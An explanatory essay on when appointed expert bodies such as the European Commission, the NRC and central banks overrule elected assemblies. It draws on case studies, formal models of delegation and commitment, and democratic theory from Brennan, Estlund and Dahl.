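# When expert bodies overrule elected assemblies in technical regulation

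## What it means for experts to overrule an assembly

On 29 April 2026 the European Parliament voted by 412 to 145, with 11 abstentions, to call on the European Commission, the EU's appointed executive, not to authorise the sale of a genetically modified soybean called MON 94637 (*Resolution on the draft Commission implementing decision*, 2026). Five weeks later the Commission authorised the soybean for ten years for every use except cultivation, relying on a favourable opinion from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) (*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1185*, 2026).

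An override is a decision by an unelected body that takes effect even though a representative assembly opposes it. An assembly here is any body that represents others and decides by deliberation: a parliament, a state or county legislature, a city council, a council of governments or, by extension, the membership of a standards body. An expert body is an appointed agency, board or council that holds power because of its knowledge. The Commission fits that description loosely, since many of its members are former politicians and the knowledge comes from EFSA. In product approvals, however, the two together do what a single regulator does elsewhere.

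*The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes how independent regulators, which once existed mainly in the United States and in sectors such as finance, became common across many policy areas and countries, especially from the 1990s. Open conflicts with assemblies are much rarer than the regulators themselves. Parliaments seldom vote on interest rates, so a central bank can act against the wishes of most members without any formal opposition. An assembly that expects to be overruled may also not bother to vote. A count of recorded overrides therefore probably understates how often experts prevail.

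### Advice, delegation and judicial review

EFSA's role in putting the soybean on sale was advisory, because its scientists could not have stopped the Commission from siding with Parliament. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, relies heavily on the distinction between advising and deciding in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*. He argues that expertise cannot justify giving a body the power to decide, because a legislature that needs knowledge could have experts publish their advice and keep the decision for itself. He thinks commitment is a better reason. Officials who do not compete for short-term popularity can hold to a goal that has wide public support, provided the legislature has stated the goal clearly enough for people to check whether officials are keeping to it.

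An assembly delegates when it gives another body the power to make decisions, and it can normally take that power back by law. Nearly every override rests on an earlier delegation, but most decisions under delegated power are not overrides, because no assembly objects to them. A defender of the Commission could say that it prevailed over Parliament in 2026 under a law that Parliament had helped to pass, the EU's 2003 regulation on genetically modified food. That is a fair argument that the override was legal, but a less persuasive one that Parliament consented to it, since most of the members who voted in 2026 had no part in passing the regulation.

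A court's ruling on a dispute between a regulator and an assembly is separate from the override itself, though the two are easily confused because courts often have the last word. In September 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US agency that licenses civil nuclear sites, allowed a private company to build a temporary store for spent reactor fuel in Andrews County, Texas. A federal appeals court threw out the licence in August 2023, ruling that the agency had no authority to grant it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Supreme Court rules against Texas in interim storage case*. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment in June 2025, by 6 to 3, on procedural grounds. Texas and its fellow challenger, the company Fasken Land and Minerals, had not become parties to the NRC's licensing proceeding, and so, according to Axios' *Supreme Court nixes Texas' challenge of nuclear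 waste license* (2025), they had no right to judicial review of the result (a court's check on whether a public body acted within the law). The NRC overrode the state by granting the licence. The Supreme Court left that licence standing, but it ruled only on who could sue and did not decide whether Texas was a good place for the waste.

### Four legal forms

The Texas dispute is about pre-emption, in which national law, or a national regulator acting under it, displaces state or local law. US federal law prevails over conflicting state law, and Congress has made a federal agency responsible for nuclear safety, so a federal licence can stand even if a state's own statutes forbid the site. The long fight over the Shoreham reactor on Long Island raised the same legal issue. A licence that survives in court may still not result in a site being built. After the 2025 ruling, a spokesman for Governor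 Greg Abbott repeated that the waste store would break state law and that the governor would not allow it. The Texas Tribune's *Supreme Court clears the way for temporary nuclear waste storage in Texas* (2025) also quotes the president of a pro-nuclear alliance, who expected the decision to change little.

The soybean case took the form of a proposal that stands unless an assembly blocks it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) sets out the steps. The Commission submits its draft to a committee of representatives of the member states. The Commission must adopt the draft if a qualified majority (the weighted majority that the EU treaties prescribe) votes for it, and may not adopt it if a qualified majority votes against it. If neither side reaches that threshold, the committee has delivered "no opinion". On matters of health protection, the Commission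 may not yet adopt the draft after this outcome, but the chair may send it to an appeal committee, also made up of member states. If the appeal committee delivers no opinion either, the Commission may adopt the draft, as happened with MON 94637.

Parliament has no vote at any stage of this process. It may tell the Commission that a draft exceeds the powers conferred by the underlying law, and the Commission must then review the draft and report whether it will keep, amend or withdraw it. The European Parliament's *Genetically modified maize DP202216 x NK603 x DAS-40278-9 and its sub-combinations* (2026) is a resolution of 8 July against a product that the Commission had authorised nine days earlier. It records 36 such objections to genetically modified organisms in the parliamentary term that ended in 2019 and 38 in the next. The outcome depends on which side has to assemble a majority, since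 a rule requiring a qualified majority in favour would have kept the soybean off the market on the same votes.

Central banks depend on a third device, which reserves decisions for officials whom politicians cannot easily dismiss or instruct. In the euro area, the European Central Bank's (ECB) *Independence* explains, neither the bank nor any member of its decision-making bodies may seek or take instructions from EU institutions, national governments or anyone else. The ECB cites the EU's Court of Justice, which has said that independence serves to shield the bank from short-term political pressure so that it can pursue stable prices, and is not an end in itself. The US Congress has used removal protection for a similar purpose, allowing the president to dismiss an official only for misconduct or neglect, not over policy.

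A private standard has no legal force until a public authority refers to it. In EU law, a harmonised standard is a technical standard that a standards body writes at the Commission's request. The law presumes that products which meet it comply with the corresponding legal requirements. Many American states and cities adopt building codes that private organisations have drafted. An override occurs when a standards organisation's board issues a standard against the wishes of its voting members, or when a standard binds people whose legislature objects to it. It is not an override if the legislature has never read the standard, though that may be a failure of scrutiny.

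### Who can take the power back

| Body | Whom it can overrule | Ways to reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Central banks | Parliaments and governments that want a different monetary policy | The bank can change course; in some countries, Britain among them, the finance ministry holds a reserve power for extreme circumstances; the legislature can amend the bank's statute. For the ECB's independence, only a treaty change will do |
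| Nuclear regulators | State and local legislatures | The regulator can amend or revoke a licence; a court can annul it; the national legislature can change the law |
| Emergency managers in Flint, Michigan | The elected city council and mayor | The state can replace the manager or reverse the order; the state legislature can repeal the statute |
| European Commission in product approvals | The European Parliament, and member states that fall short of a qualified majority | The appeal committee can block a draft beforehand; afterwards the Commission can repeal its decision, the EU's courts can annul it, or Parliament and the Council can change the law |
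| Standards boards | Their own members, and indirectly the legislatures that rely on their standards | Members can use internal appeals; a public authority can stop referring to the standard |

A reserve power is a legal right of elected politicians to reverse an expert body's decision in a particular case. Without one, they have to change the law behind the decision. They can do this in most of these cases because the body exists by ordinary statute. The ECB is the exception. Article 129 of the treaty on the EU's functioning, in *Part Three Union Policies and Internal Actions*, lets Parliament and the Council amend some provisions of the bank's Statute by ordinary legislation, on matters such as statistics, payment systems and staff. These provisions do not include the bank's independence, which rests on Article 130 of the treaty itself. *On the institutional independence of the European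 Central Bank* concludes that no parliament, European or national, can alter the bank's mandate, because a change needs unanimity among the member states.

However, repeal is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the overruled assembly often lacks the power to repeal the law. Flint's city council could not rewrite Michigan's emergency manager law, and the Texas legislature cannot amend a federal statute. Even the European Parliament needs the Council's agreement to change the law. In December 2020 its members voted for a rule that would bar the Commission from authorising genetically modified organisms without a qualified majority in favour, and in July 2026 they were still asking the Council to take up the proposal, according to the European Parliament resolution on maize.

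Legislatures sometimes take powers back. Rangoni (2022), in *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*, uses "de-delegation" to describe when politicians reverse or revise the original grant of power to a regulator. Whether they want to may depend on how long they expect to govern. Gabriele Gratton and Jacob Edenhofer argue in ProMarket that a majority that fears losing office has a reason to hand decisions to experts as insurance, while one confident of staying would rather keep control.

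### Legal independence, actual independence and capture

Legal independence is the freedom from political control that statute gives an agency, and actual independence is the freedom it has in its daily work. Gilardi's index of legal independence covers four things: the terms on which the agency's head and board hold office, its formal relationship with elected politicians (including whether they may overturn its decisions), its control over its own money and staff, and its powers. On this index, regulators of energy, telecommunications and finance score consistently higher than those responsible for food safety and the environment. Maggetti's measure of actual independence uses other evidence, such as how often people move between the agency and politics, how partisan appointments are, and how much outsiders influence the budget.

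A regulator's independence in law can differ from its independence in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti report that Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, and Sweden's less. Across 16 European regulators, legal independence accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in actual independence. The sample is too small to rule out a link, since the estimated slope of 0.37, with a standard error of 0.43, is compatible with both no relationship and a strong one. Even so, a reader cannot safely infer an agency's conduct from its statute.

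A regulator that is independent of politicians may still not be independent of industry. Capture is a regulator's habit of serving the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler, who set out the theory in 1971, pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then controlled entry to the American airline business. Since its creation in 1938, the board had not let a single new airline into the main domestic routes. Capture matters for overrides because insulating a regulator from a legislature's short-term demands can also insulate it from the legislature's complaints about favours to industry.

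### Input, throughput and output legitimacy

An expert body that overrules an elected assembly needs people to accept its decision for some reason other than election. Political scientists usually distinguish input legitimacy from output legitimacy, a distinction that Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, traces to David Easton's work on political systems in the 1960s and Fritz Scharpf's later writing on the EU. A decision has input legitimacy when people accept it because citizens had a say in it, for example by electing a parliament, and output legitimacy when they accept it because it produces good results. The ECB is a standard example of output legitimacy, since few euro-area citizens have any say over interest rates but all of them can see what happens to prices.

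Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from fair and open procedure between the input and the output. Her later article *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) lists its criteria as efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. As a small example, EFSA considered member states' questions and concerns from a consultation before reaching its opinion on the soybean.

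The scheme helps to separate complaints that are usually made together. When members of Parliament speak of a "democratic deficit" in these approvals, they are objecting to a lack of input. Their resolution on the soybean also criticized the quality of the safety assessment, a problem that voting could not resolve. Schmidt holds that the three kinds of legitimacy affect one another, for better or worse, and that one can increase without reducing the others. Whether good results can make up for a lack of input is a harder question, and partly an empirical one.

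### Laws that lag and knowledge that goes stale

The most practical argument for expert power is that technology can change faster than policymakers can write rules for it, which writers on regulation call the pacing problem. An article in Lawfare says legislators must then choose between premature regulation and continued study, and considers premature regulation more damaging. Delegation can avoid this choice. The legislature sets the aim once, in general terms, and an agency fills in the details as products appear. For example, the EU's 2003 regulation on genetically modified food still applied in 2026 to a soybean with newly designed insect-killing proteins.

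*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) treats hurried responses to technology as a greater danger than slow law, because they may sacrifice the law's durability and its equal application to everyone. On this view, a general rule can cover new cases without a legislature or an agency having to rush. The argument is strongest where the new harm resembles an old one, such as fraud or negligence. It is less useful for deciding in advance whether a novel product is safe enough to sell.

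Expert knowledge also lags behind technology. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* describes an "information problem" in which a technology's risks become visible only once it has matured and many people use it. An agency that decides early therefore has little more experience to draw on than the legislature does, and its advantage may be smallest when the technology is newest. Later, the danger is that officials keep using outdated methods. Members of the European Parliament made roughly this charge in the soybean case, complaining that the assessment had not used the most advanced sequencing methods to look for unintended changes in the plant's genome. EFSA had found nothing in the molecular data that called for further safety work, and a resolution by politicians is weak evidence that it missed something. But the authorisation runs for ten years from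 a 2025 scientific opinion, and the company's annual monitoring reports will be useful only if someone at the Commission is willing to reopen the decision because of them.

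## Formal models of when to hand decisions to experts

Tucker's case for letting unelected officials decide rests on commitment, an idea economists have modelled mathematically since the 1970s. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) illustrates the underlying problem with the example of a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody built houses. But once houses are there, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees, and people who foresee this will build. A government that always takes the best action available at the time therefore ends up with houses on the flood plain and pays for the dams, which is worse than if it had banned building from the start.

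Economists call a policy time inconsistent when it is best to promise but no longer best to carry out when the time comes. This can happen without ignorance or bad faith. In Kydland and Prescott's model, everyone agrees on the goal and policymakers know exactly what their actions will do. Patents raise the same difficulty. A government would gain by cancelling patents on existing inventions, but inventors who expected that would stop inventing.

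### Inflation that buys nothing

Monetary policy became the standard example. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, treated it as a repeated game between a policymaker and the public. Alesina and Stella (2010), in *The Politics of Monetary Policy*, give a compact version, in which output depends on surprise inflation:

y = π − πᵉ + ε

Here y is output measured from its normal level, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they agreed their wages, and ε is a random shock that averages zero. Firms produce more when prices rise faster than the wage agreements allowed for. Society's loss is

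L = ½[π² + λ(y − k)²]

The ideal inflation rate is zero. The desired level of output, k, is above zero because taxes and restrictions in the labour market hold normal output down. The weight λ measures how much society cares about output relative to inflation.

The policymaker sees the shock and then chooses π, when πᵉ is already fixed. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

π = λ(πᵉ + k − ε) / (1 + λ)

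People understand the policymaker's incentives, so they expect the average value of this expression. Taking averages on both sides gives πᵉ = λk, and therefore

π = λk − [λ / (1 + λ)]ε

With λ = 0.5 and k = 2, inflation averages 1 per cent, but output still averages its normal level of zero because people expect the policymaker to inflate to raise output. This excess inflation is called the inflation bias. The second term is useful because it lets the policymaker soften shocks. When a shock would otherwise cut output by one point, the policymaker lets inflation rise by a third of a point, and output falls by only two-thirds of a point.

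A promise of zero inflation would help if people could rely on it. Without shocks, society's loss is 1 if the policymaker keeps the promise and 1.5 under discretion. But if the policymaker breaks the promise once, while people still believe it, the loss is only 0.67. Barro and Gordon asked whether fear of losing credibility could prevent such a breach. Suppose that one breach leads people to expect the discretionary outcome for one period. The breach lowers the loss by 0.33 now and raises it by 0.5 in the next period, so the policymaker will keep the promise only if next period's losses matter at least two-thirds as much to them as today's. As Alesina and Stella point out, a politician with an election coming may be less patient than that.

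### Rogoff's conservative banker

Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) proposed appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. In the formula, the banker's λ replaces society's. With λ = 0.1, average inflation falls from 1 to 0.2, but the response to a shock falls from 1/3 to 1/11. A shock that would take one point off output if the central bank did not respond now takes off 10/11 of a point. Whether society benefits depends on how large the shocks are.

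| Arrangement | Average inflation | Response to a shock | Society's expected loss, shocks with standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion with society's weight (λ = 0.5) | 1 | 1/3 | 1.67 | 2.17 | 4.17 |
| Inflation fixed at zero | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Conservative banker (λ = 0.1) | 0.2 | 1/11 | 1.23 | 1.86 | 4.39 |

The conservative banker beats discretion until the standard deviation of shocks reaches 3.3. Rogoff proved that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation, so a banker who cares only about inflation is never the best choice. In this example, the ideal λ is about 0.19 when the standard deviation is 2, and it moves towards society's value of 0.5 as shocks grow.

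The appointment achieves nothing unless the banker can resist the government. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1998), in *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness*, treat actual policy as a weighted average of what the bank and society want. The result then depends on the bank's share of control multiplied by the extra weight it puts on inflation compared with society. A bank with half the control needs a banker with twice the extra weight to get the same result, which suggests that a government can undo some legal independence by appointing people who put less weight on inflation.

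Rogoff's model also offers an explanation for why a legislature might accept being overruled. *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* (Rogoff, 1986) describes a Congress that complains that its central banker keeps interest rates too high and then reappoints him. Both actions are sincere. Once wages are set, members want more inflation, but before the next round of wage agreements they want people to expect less. On this reading, the legislature consented in advance to decisions that it opposes when they arrive. An outside observer would find it hard to tell such a legislature from one that simply dislikes the policy and cannot stop it.

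Dziuda and Pflueger (2026), in *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank*, argue that politicians who care only about winning elections would appoint a central banker even more averse to inflation than is good for society. In their model, voters keep a slightly incompetent government because an unknown challenger is riskier. A hawkish banker helps the incumbent by holding down the inflation that a weak government would otherwise cause, and by doing less to cushion the economy if the challenger turns out badly. One drawback is higher average unemployment, because more weak governments survive. The same government may still press its banker to loosen policy before an election. Ronald Reagan reappointed Paul Volcker, a well-known hawk, as chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1983, although his team had pressed Volcker at least once not to raise rates before the 1982 midterms.

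Lars Svensson, in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, proposes keeping a banker with society's own λ and setting an inflation target below the rate society wants. In the example, the target would be −1. The bias of 1 then brings average inflation to zero, while the response to shocks stays at 1/3. The expected loss at a standard deviation of 2 is 1.67, lower than any in the table. A contract that fines the banker for each point of inflation could do the same. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, object that the target or contract would have to be enforced by the same government whose promises nobody believed in the first place. They also note that real examples of either device are hard to find.

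### Lohmann's costly reserve power

Tucker, in *How Can Central Banks Deliver Credible Commitment and Be "Emergency Institutions"?*, observes that people expect central banks to be systematic in normal times and flexible in emergencies. Susanne Lohmann's 1992 article *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* models an arrangement meant to provide both. The government appoints a conservative central banker but keeps the power to overrule the banker at a cost, c, which might be a political scandal or an awkward debate in parliament.

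Take the banker with λ = 0.1 and hold expected inflation at 0.2. The banker would choose inflation of (2.2 − ε)/11, and the government, with λ = 0.5, would choose (2.2 − ε)/3. By imposing its own choice the government would reduce society's loss by

0.044 × (2.2 − ε)²

If c = 1, overruling the banker is worthwhile when this quantity exceeds 1, which happens when ε is below about −2.6 or above about 7.0. These thresholds are not symmetric around zero because the government wants output above normal even when there is no shock. A moderate boom already provides that extra output, and at ε = 2.2 the government and the banker would choose the same policy. If shocks follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, about one in ten falls below the lower threshold and almost none rises above the upper one.

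Even so, the government rarely has to act, because the banker can anticipate its intervention. Suppose that ε = −3. If the banker chose its preferred inflation of 0.47, the government would step in and impose 1.73. The banker therefore prefers to choose 0.58, which is just enough to make the government indifferent between acting and holding back. For small shocks, inflation still changes by 1/11 of a point per point of shock, but beyond the threshold it changes by a third of a point for each further point, as society would like.

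The public would expect some of these concessions, so true average inflation would be a little above 0.2 and the thresholds would move slightly. Lohmann solves for expectations and thresholds together. She concludes that the best cost of overruling the banker is above zero but finite. At zero cost the banker is powerless and the full inflation bias returns, while at infinite cost the banker is never overruled, as in Rogoff's model.

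Mihov and Sibert think this result requires too much of governments. The government must be able to choose both the banker's preferences and the cost of overruling the banker, and people must trust it to intervene in a crisis and to stay out otherwise. No statute can define exactly when a crisis begins, so an opportunistic government may claim there is one when it suits. They prefer a committee whose members serve overlapping terms. Newly appointed members who favour higher inflation have a reason to vote for low inflation at first, to build a reputation, but after a severe shock they vote for the higher inflation they prefer. This produces a similar pattern, and the government's only role is to appoint the members.

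### Four real reserve powers

Several countries have written something like Lohmann's device into law. Section 14 of Canada's *Bank of Canada Act* (1985) requires the finance minister and the bank's governor to consult regularly. If they still disagree, the minister may, with the cabinet's approval, give the governor a written directive in specific terms and for a specified period. The bank must obey it, and the government must publish it immediately, which is much of what deters ministers from using the power. In *Don't Take It for Granted*, Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl (2025) call for more parliamentary oversight of this power, which the Act gives to ministers.

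Mihov and Sibert report that the British Treasury may instruct the Bank of England on monetary policy for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances". It is less clear whether New Zealand's government has a similar power. Section 12 of the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989* allowed the government to direct the bank to pursue a different economic objective. But an Australian Treasury official told senators in 2024 that New Zealand's executive had no power to overrule its central bank, so the provision may not have survived the new statute passed in 2021. New Zealand's Parliament can change the bank's objectives by legislation, though this is slower. According to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, an amending bill of 2023 removed employment from those objectives and left low and stable inflation as the only goal, which in the model is equivalent to lowering the banker's λ.

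Australia has debated its reserve power most openly. Section 11 of the Reserve Bank Act 1959 lets the government overrule the bank if the two cannot agree. If it does, the government must give both houses of parliament a copy of its order and both sides' accounts of the dispute. An independent review of the bank recommended repealing this power in 2023, and a government bill that November would have done so.

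A Senate committee heard both sides in February 2024, and its report includes the Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill*. Gordon de Brouwer, a member of the review panel, said that no government had ever used section 11, that similar countries had nothing comparable, and that the power belonged mainly to the executive, while parliament could always legislate. His comparison with other countries is weak because Canada and Britain both have such a power. Ian Macfarlane, a former governor of the bank, defended section 11 from the bank's side. He thought the procedure was so demanding that governments would use it only in rare and extreme cases, and that without it they would write legislation hastily in a crisis. The economist Steven Hamilton recalled the 1930s, when the chair of the Commonwealth Bank, then Australia's central bank, refused to lend to the elected Scullin government, which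 had no recourse.

Parliament kept the power in section 11. The Senate passed the bill on 28 November 2024 with three amendments from the Greens, and it became law the next day, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Bill 2023* (2023). MNI's *RBA* reports that the Greens, whose votes the government needed, had made keeping section 11 a condition of their support. Earlier in the talks, they had also wanted the government to use the power to force cuts in interest rates, but Labor, the governing party, did not agree, according to AAP's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light*. Serious consequences for using the power should deter governments from this kind of intervention.

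In Lohmann's model, a reserve power can go unused because the bank gives way first, because using the power would always do more harm than good, or because shocks have stayed small for a long time. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need evidence that the bank changed its policy because it feared a directive. Section 11's record alone therefore does not show that the power is harmless or useless.

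Rogoff took seriously the objection that central bank independence is an illusion because a bank that truly defied the government would lose its authority at once, with or without a reserve power. He answered that legislatures move slowly and that debtors and creditors want different things from monetary policy, so someone always has a reason to delay. It follows that an expert body's override is most likely to last when the assembly is divided, since a unanimous assembly could change the law quickly.

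### Pandering, talent and uncertainty

Elections can distort decisions even when no promise is involved. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole's 2004 article *The Politician and the Judge* considers an official who knows which of two policies is better for the public, while voters have only a general opinion. Some officials share the public's interests and some do not. If voters will not learn before the next election whether the decision was right, an official who badly wants to keep office chooses the popular policy regardless of which is better, which Maskin and Tirole call pandering. Voters then cannot tell from the decision which kind of official they have, because both kinds make the same choice.

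Suppose that the popular policy is right 60 per cent of the time and that 75 per cent of officials share the public's interests. A politician who panders to voters is right 60 per cent of the time, while an official who cannot be voted out, the "judge" of the title, follows his or her own view and is right 75 per cent of the time. If the popular policy were right 80 per cent of the time, voters would do better to decide the matter directly. Elections regain their advantage when officials care less about staying in office, or when results arrive quickly enough for voters to remove those who chose badly. The case for insulating an official from elections is strongest on technical questions where voters know little and the consequences appear slowly, although these conditions also make it hard to notice when a judge is one of the 25 per cent who do not share the public's interests.

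Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini's 2007 article *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* assumes that politicians want to do well enough to be re-elected, while bureaucrats want to look talented to colleagues and future employers. When nobody knows who has the ability a task requires, good results reveal a lot about talent, which gives the bureaucrat a strong reason to work hard. The same uncertainty weakens the politician's effort, because a little more work is less likely to decide the election. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that bureaucrats suit technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort. For tasks that redistribute income, the answer is ambiguous and depends on how precisely the bureaucrat can be instructed. Politicians prefer to keep those tasks whether or not that is best for society.

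Many decisions that regulators and assemblies dispute are partly technical and partly political. Choosing a site for nuclear waste requires geology and engineering, but it also determines which community will live beside the waste.

*Delegating Powers* (1999), by David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, models when a legislature will choose to delegate. In the model, the US Congress can write detailed law itself or leave the details to an agency that knows more but wants something different. In a simplified version, suppose the result of any law differs from its intention by an unpredictable amount with standard deviation s, and the agency's preferred result differs from the legislature's by d. If losses rise with the square of the error, the expected loss is s² from legislating in detail and d² from delegating, so the legislature should delegate when d is smaller than s. With s = 2 and d = 1,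 delegation cuts the expected loss from 4 to 1.

Epstein and O'Halloran tested this on some 250 major American laws passed after the Second World War, and found that Congress gave less discretion to the executive when the other party held the presidency. This fits the theory's account of what legislators do, but it provides little evidence about whether the public gained. The model also leaves out Tucker's alternative, in which experts only advise. That would avoid both losses if the advice were honest, but an agency with different aims has a reason to distort it. Its advice is least reliable when d is large, which is also when delegation causes the greatest loss.

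### When the goal is vague, disputed or beyond the experts

All of these models depend on some way to judge results. In the inflation model, if the public cannot observe the shock, it cannot tell whether high inflation reflects a broken promise or bad luck, so a central bank can no longer build a reputation for following a flexible rule. Alesina and Stella show that the practical choice is then between a simple fixed rule and discretion, and that discretion is better only if the variance of the shocks exceeds k²(1 + λ). In the example this threshold is 6, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4. The bureaucrat in Alesina and Tabellini's model also depends on visible results, because colleagues cannot reward good work they cannot see. A safety regulator's success consists largely of accidents that do not happen, so its peers have little evidence for judging its work.

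Agreement on the goal matters at least as much. Kydland and Prescott assumed it, and the conservative banker is hard to justify without it. Consider people who fear unemployment more than most and whose own λ is 2. They gain as much as anyone from lower average inflation, but they suffer more when the banker fails to cushion a shock. At a standard deviation of 2, society as a whole is better off with the conservative banker than with discretion, but these people are worse off. They are better off with the banker only when the standard deviation is below about 1.2. It would be misleading to describe an override as the enforcement of their own earlier promise, because to them it is a loss to an opponent with different values.

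The argument for commitment also fails when nobody wants to push output above normal (k = 0). There is then no inflation bias to correct, and a conservative banker only makes the response to shocks worse. Similarly, an assembly that disagrees with its experts about safety may have no short-term temptation, only a different and stable view of how much risk is acceptable.

Rogoff's conservative banker lowers average inflation by having different preferences, and would do so even with forecasts no better than the finance minister's. The arguments for delegating to Maskin and Tirole's judge and Epstein and O'Halloran's agency, however, depend on expertise. If an agency can remove only a share r of the uncertainty, the loss from delegating is d² + (1 − r)s², and the legislature should delegate only when d² is less than rs². With the earlier numbers, the agency has to remove at least a quarter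 of the uncertainty for delegation to be worthwhile. An agency assessing a technology with almost no operating history may fall short of that, and the legislature would then do better to write the rule itself.

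## Arguments from democratic theory for and against expert vetoes

In Epstein and O'Halloran's model, a legislature delegates a decision to an agency when it expects the agency to make a smaller error. Philosophers of democracy ask whether making smaller errors can give anyone the right to overrule elected representatives. Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that it can, and defends epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to citizens who know more about politics.

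One of his designs is a council with a veto over legislation. The council "has no power to make law" but "has the power to unmake law" (quoted in Kogelmann, 2022, *Finding the Epistocrats*), and it cannot appoint officials or issue regulations. Any citizen who passes a competency test may join. The economist Bryan Caplan has proposed a narrower version, in which the US president's Council of Economic Advisers could veto "uneconomical" laws.

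The argument for such a veto has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, whatever the number of votes for them.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions those are.
3. Bad decisions harm people who did not choose them.
4. Therefore people who know better may block the bad decisions of people who know less.

Brennan's evidence about knowledge comes mostly from surveys of voters, and he attributes their ignorance to incentives. In the Los Angeles Times (2016), he argues that most people would learn enough economics to pass an introductory exam for $10 million, but not for a 1 in 100 million chance of that prize, which is worth ten cents on average. A single vote is about as unlikely to change anything, so voters have little reason to study.

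Brennan supports the premise about harm with an analogy to criminal juries. If jurors ignored the evidence, could not follow it or took a bribe, the defendant would have a right to a new trial. He thinks citizens have the same kind of right against an incompetent electorate, because its decisions also impose serious harm on people who cannot opt out.

Even if the argument works, it applies to few of the overrides in this field. A nuclear regulator that licenses a waste store is not blocking a law, and a central bank has to set some interest rate. A veto can also do harm, because it keeps the old law in force. If an assembly passes 100 laws, 30 of them harmful, and a council judges each law correctly 80 per cent of the time, the council blocks 24 harmful laws and 14 good ones. If only 15 of the laws are harmful, it blocks 12 harmful laws and 17 good ones. When a harmful law does as much damage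 as a good law does good, the veto does more good than harm only if the council is right more often than the assembly, even if the council's members know more than the average voter.

### Estlund on experts and bosses

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at identifying them. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he denies that this knowledge gives them a right to rule, and he calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so political authority needs some other basis. Estlund asks the reader to imagine that one religion is true. If knowledge gave authority, its followers could rule everyone else,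 including people who honestly doubt it.

Estlund proposes that a justification for political power must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. Crazy or vicious points of view do not qualify, but many mistaken ones do. He conjectures that no ranking of citizens into wiser and less wise would pass this test. One reason, he argued in a debate with Caplan on Cato Unbound (2006), is that educated people may share a bias that offsets the benefit of their education. Researchers can control for race, class, gender and religion because they know these matter, but there may be other biases that nobody has noticed yet.

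Caplan answered in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason for ruling than "because there are more of us". But Estlund rests democracy on more than numbers. He thinks democratic laws bind people because democratic procedure does better than chance and does not require anyone to accept a ranking of citizens. If only fairness mattered, he argues, a coin toss would do as well as an election. He too compares democratic procedure with a jury, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth. Caplan also suspected that the acceptability test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. This objection has some force, since the test's result depends on which points of view qualify and Estlund leaves that list open.

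Brennan replies differently, with an argument that Econlib (2011) singled out as the highlight of an earlier article of his. He agrees that superior knowledge is not enough to justify power over others, but claims that incompetence disqualifies people from holding such power, as it disqualifies the bad jury. This avoids the fallacy, but disqualifying one decision-maker does not show that a particular council should take over, which needs a separate justification.

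In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund says that there can be legitimate bosses and that he objects only to "because I know best" as the reason for their authority. An agency acting under a statute, such as a central bank, can answer that elected legislators gave it the job. His objection therefore applies more strongly to Brennan's council than to most existing regulators, but it does not explain why an old grant of power should prevail over an assembly that now disagrees.

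### Dahl on the moral content of technical choices

The political scientist Robert Dahl disputed the idea that experts know better. He made this argument in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) and in *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture in Chile based on the book. He opposed guardianship, which means rule by an elite that claims both superior knowledge and the virtue to use it for the public good. Dahl argued that moral judgements, such as what risk of war is permissible for the sake of deterring one, are needed even in decisions about nuclear weapons, which seemed the best case for guardianship because few subjects are as technical. He added that nothing in a weapons specialist's training makes him better at those judgements.

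He borrowed an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A new strain of flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average, so epidemiology cannot settle the choice, which depends on how people feel about risk. Most people choose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, but switch to the gamble when they read the same outcomes in terms of deaths. Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones.

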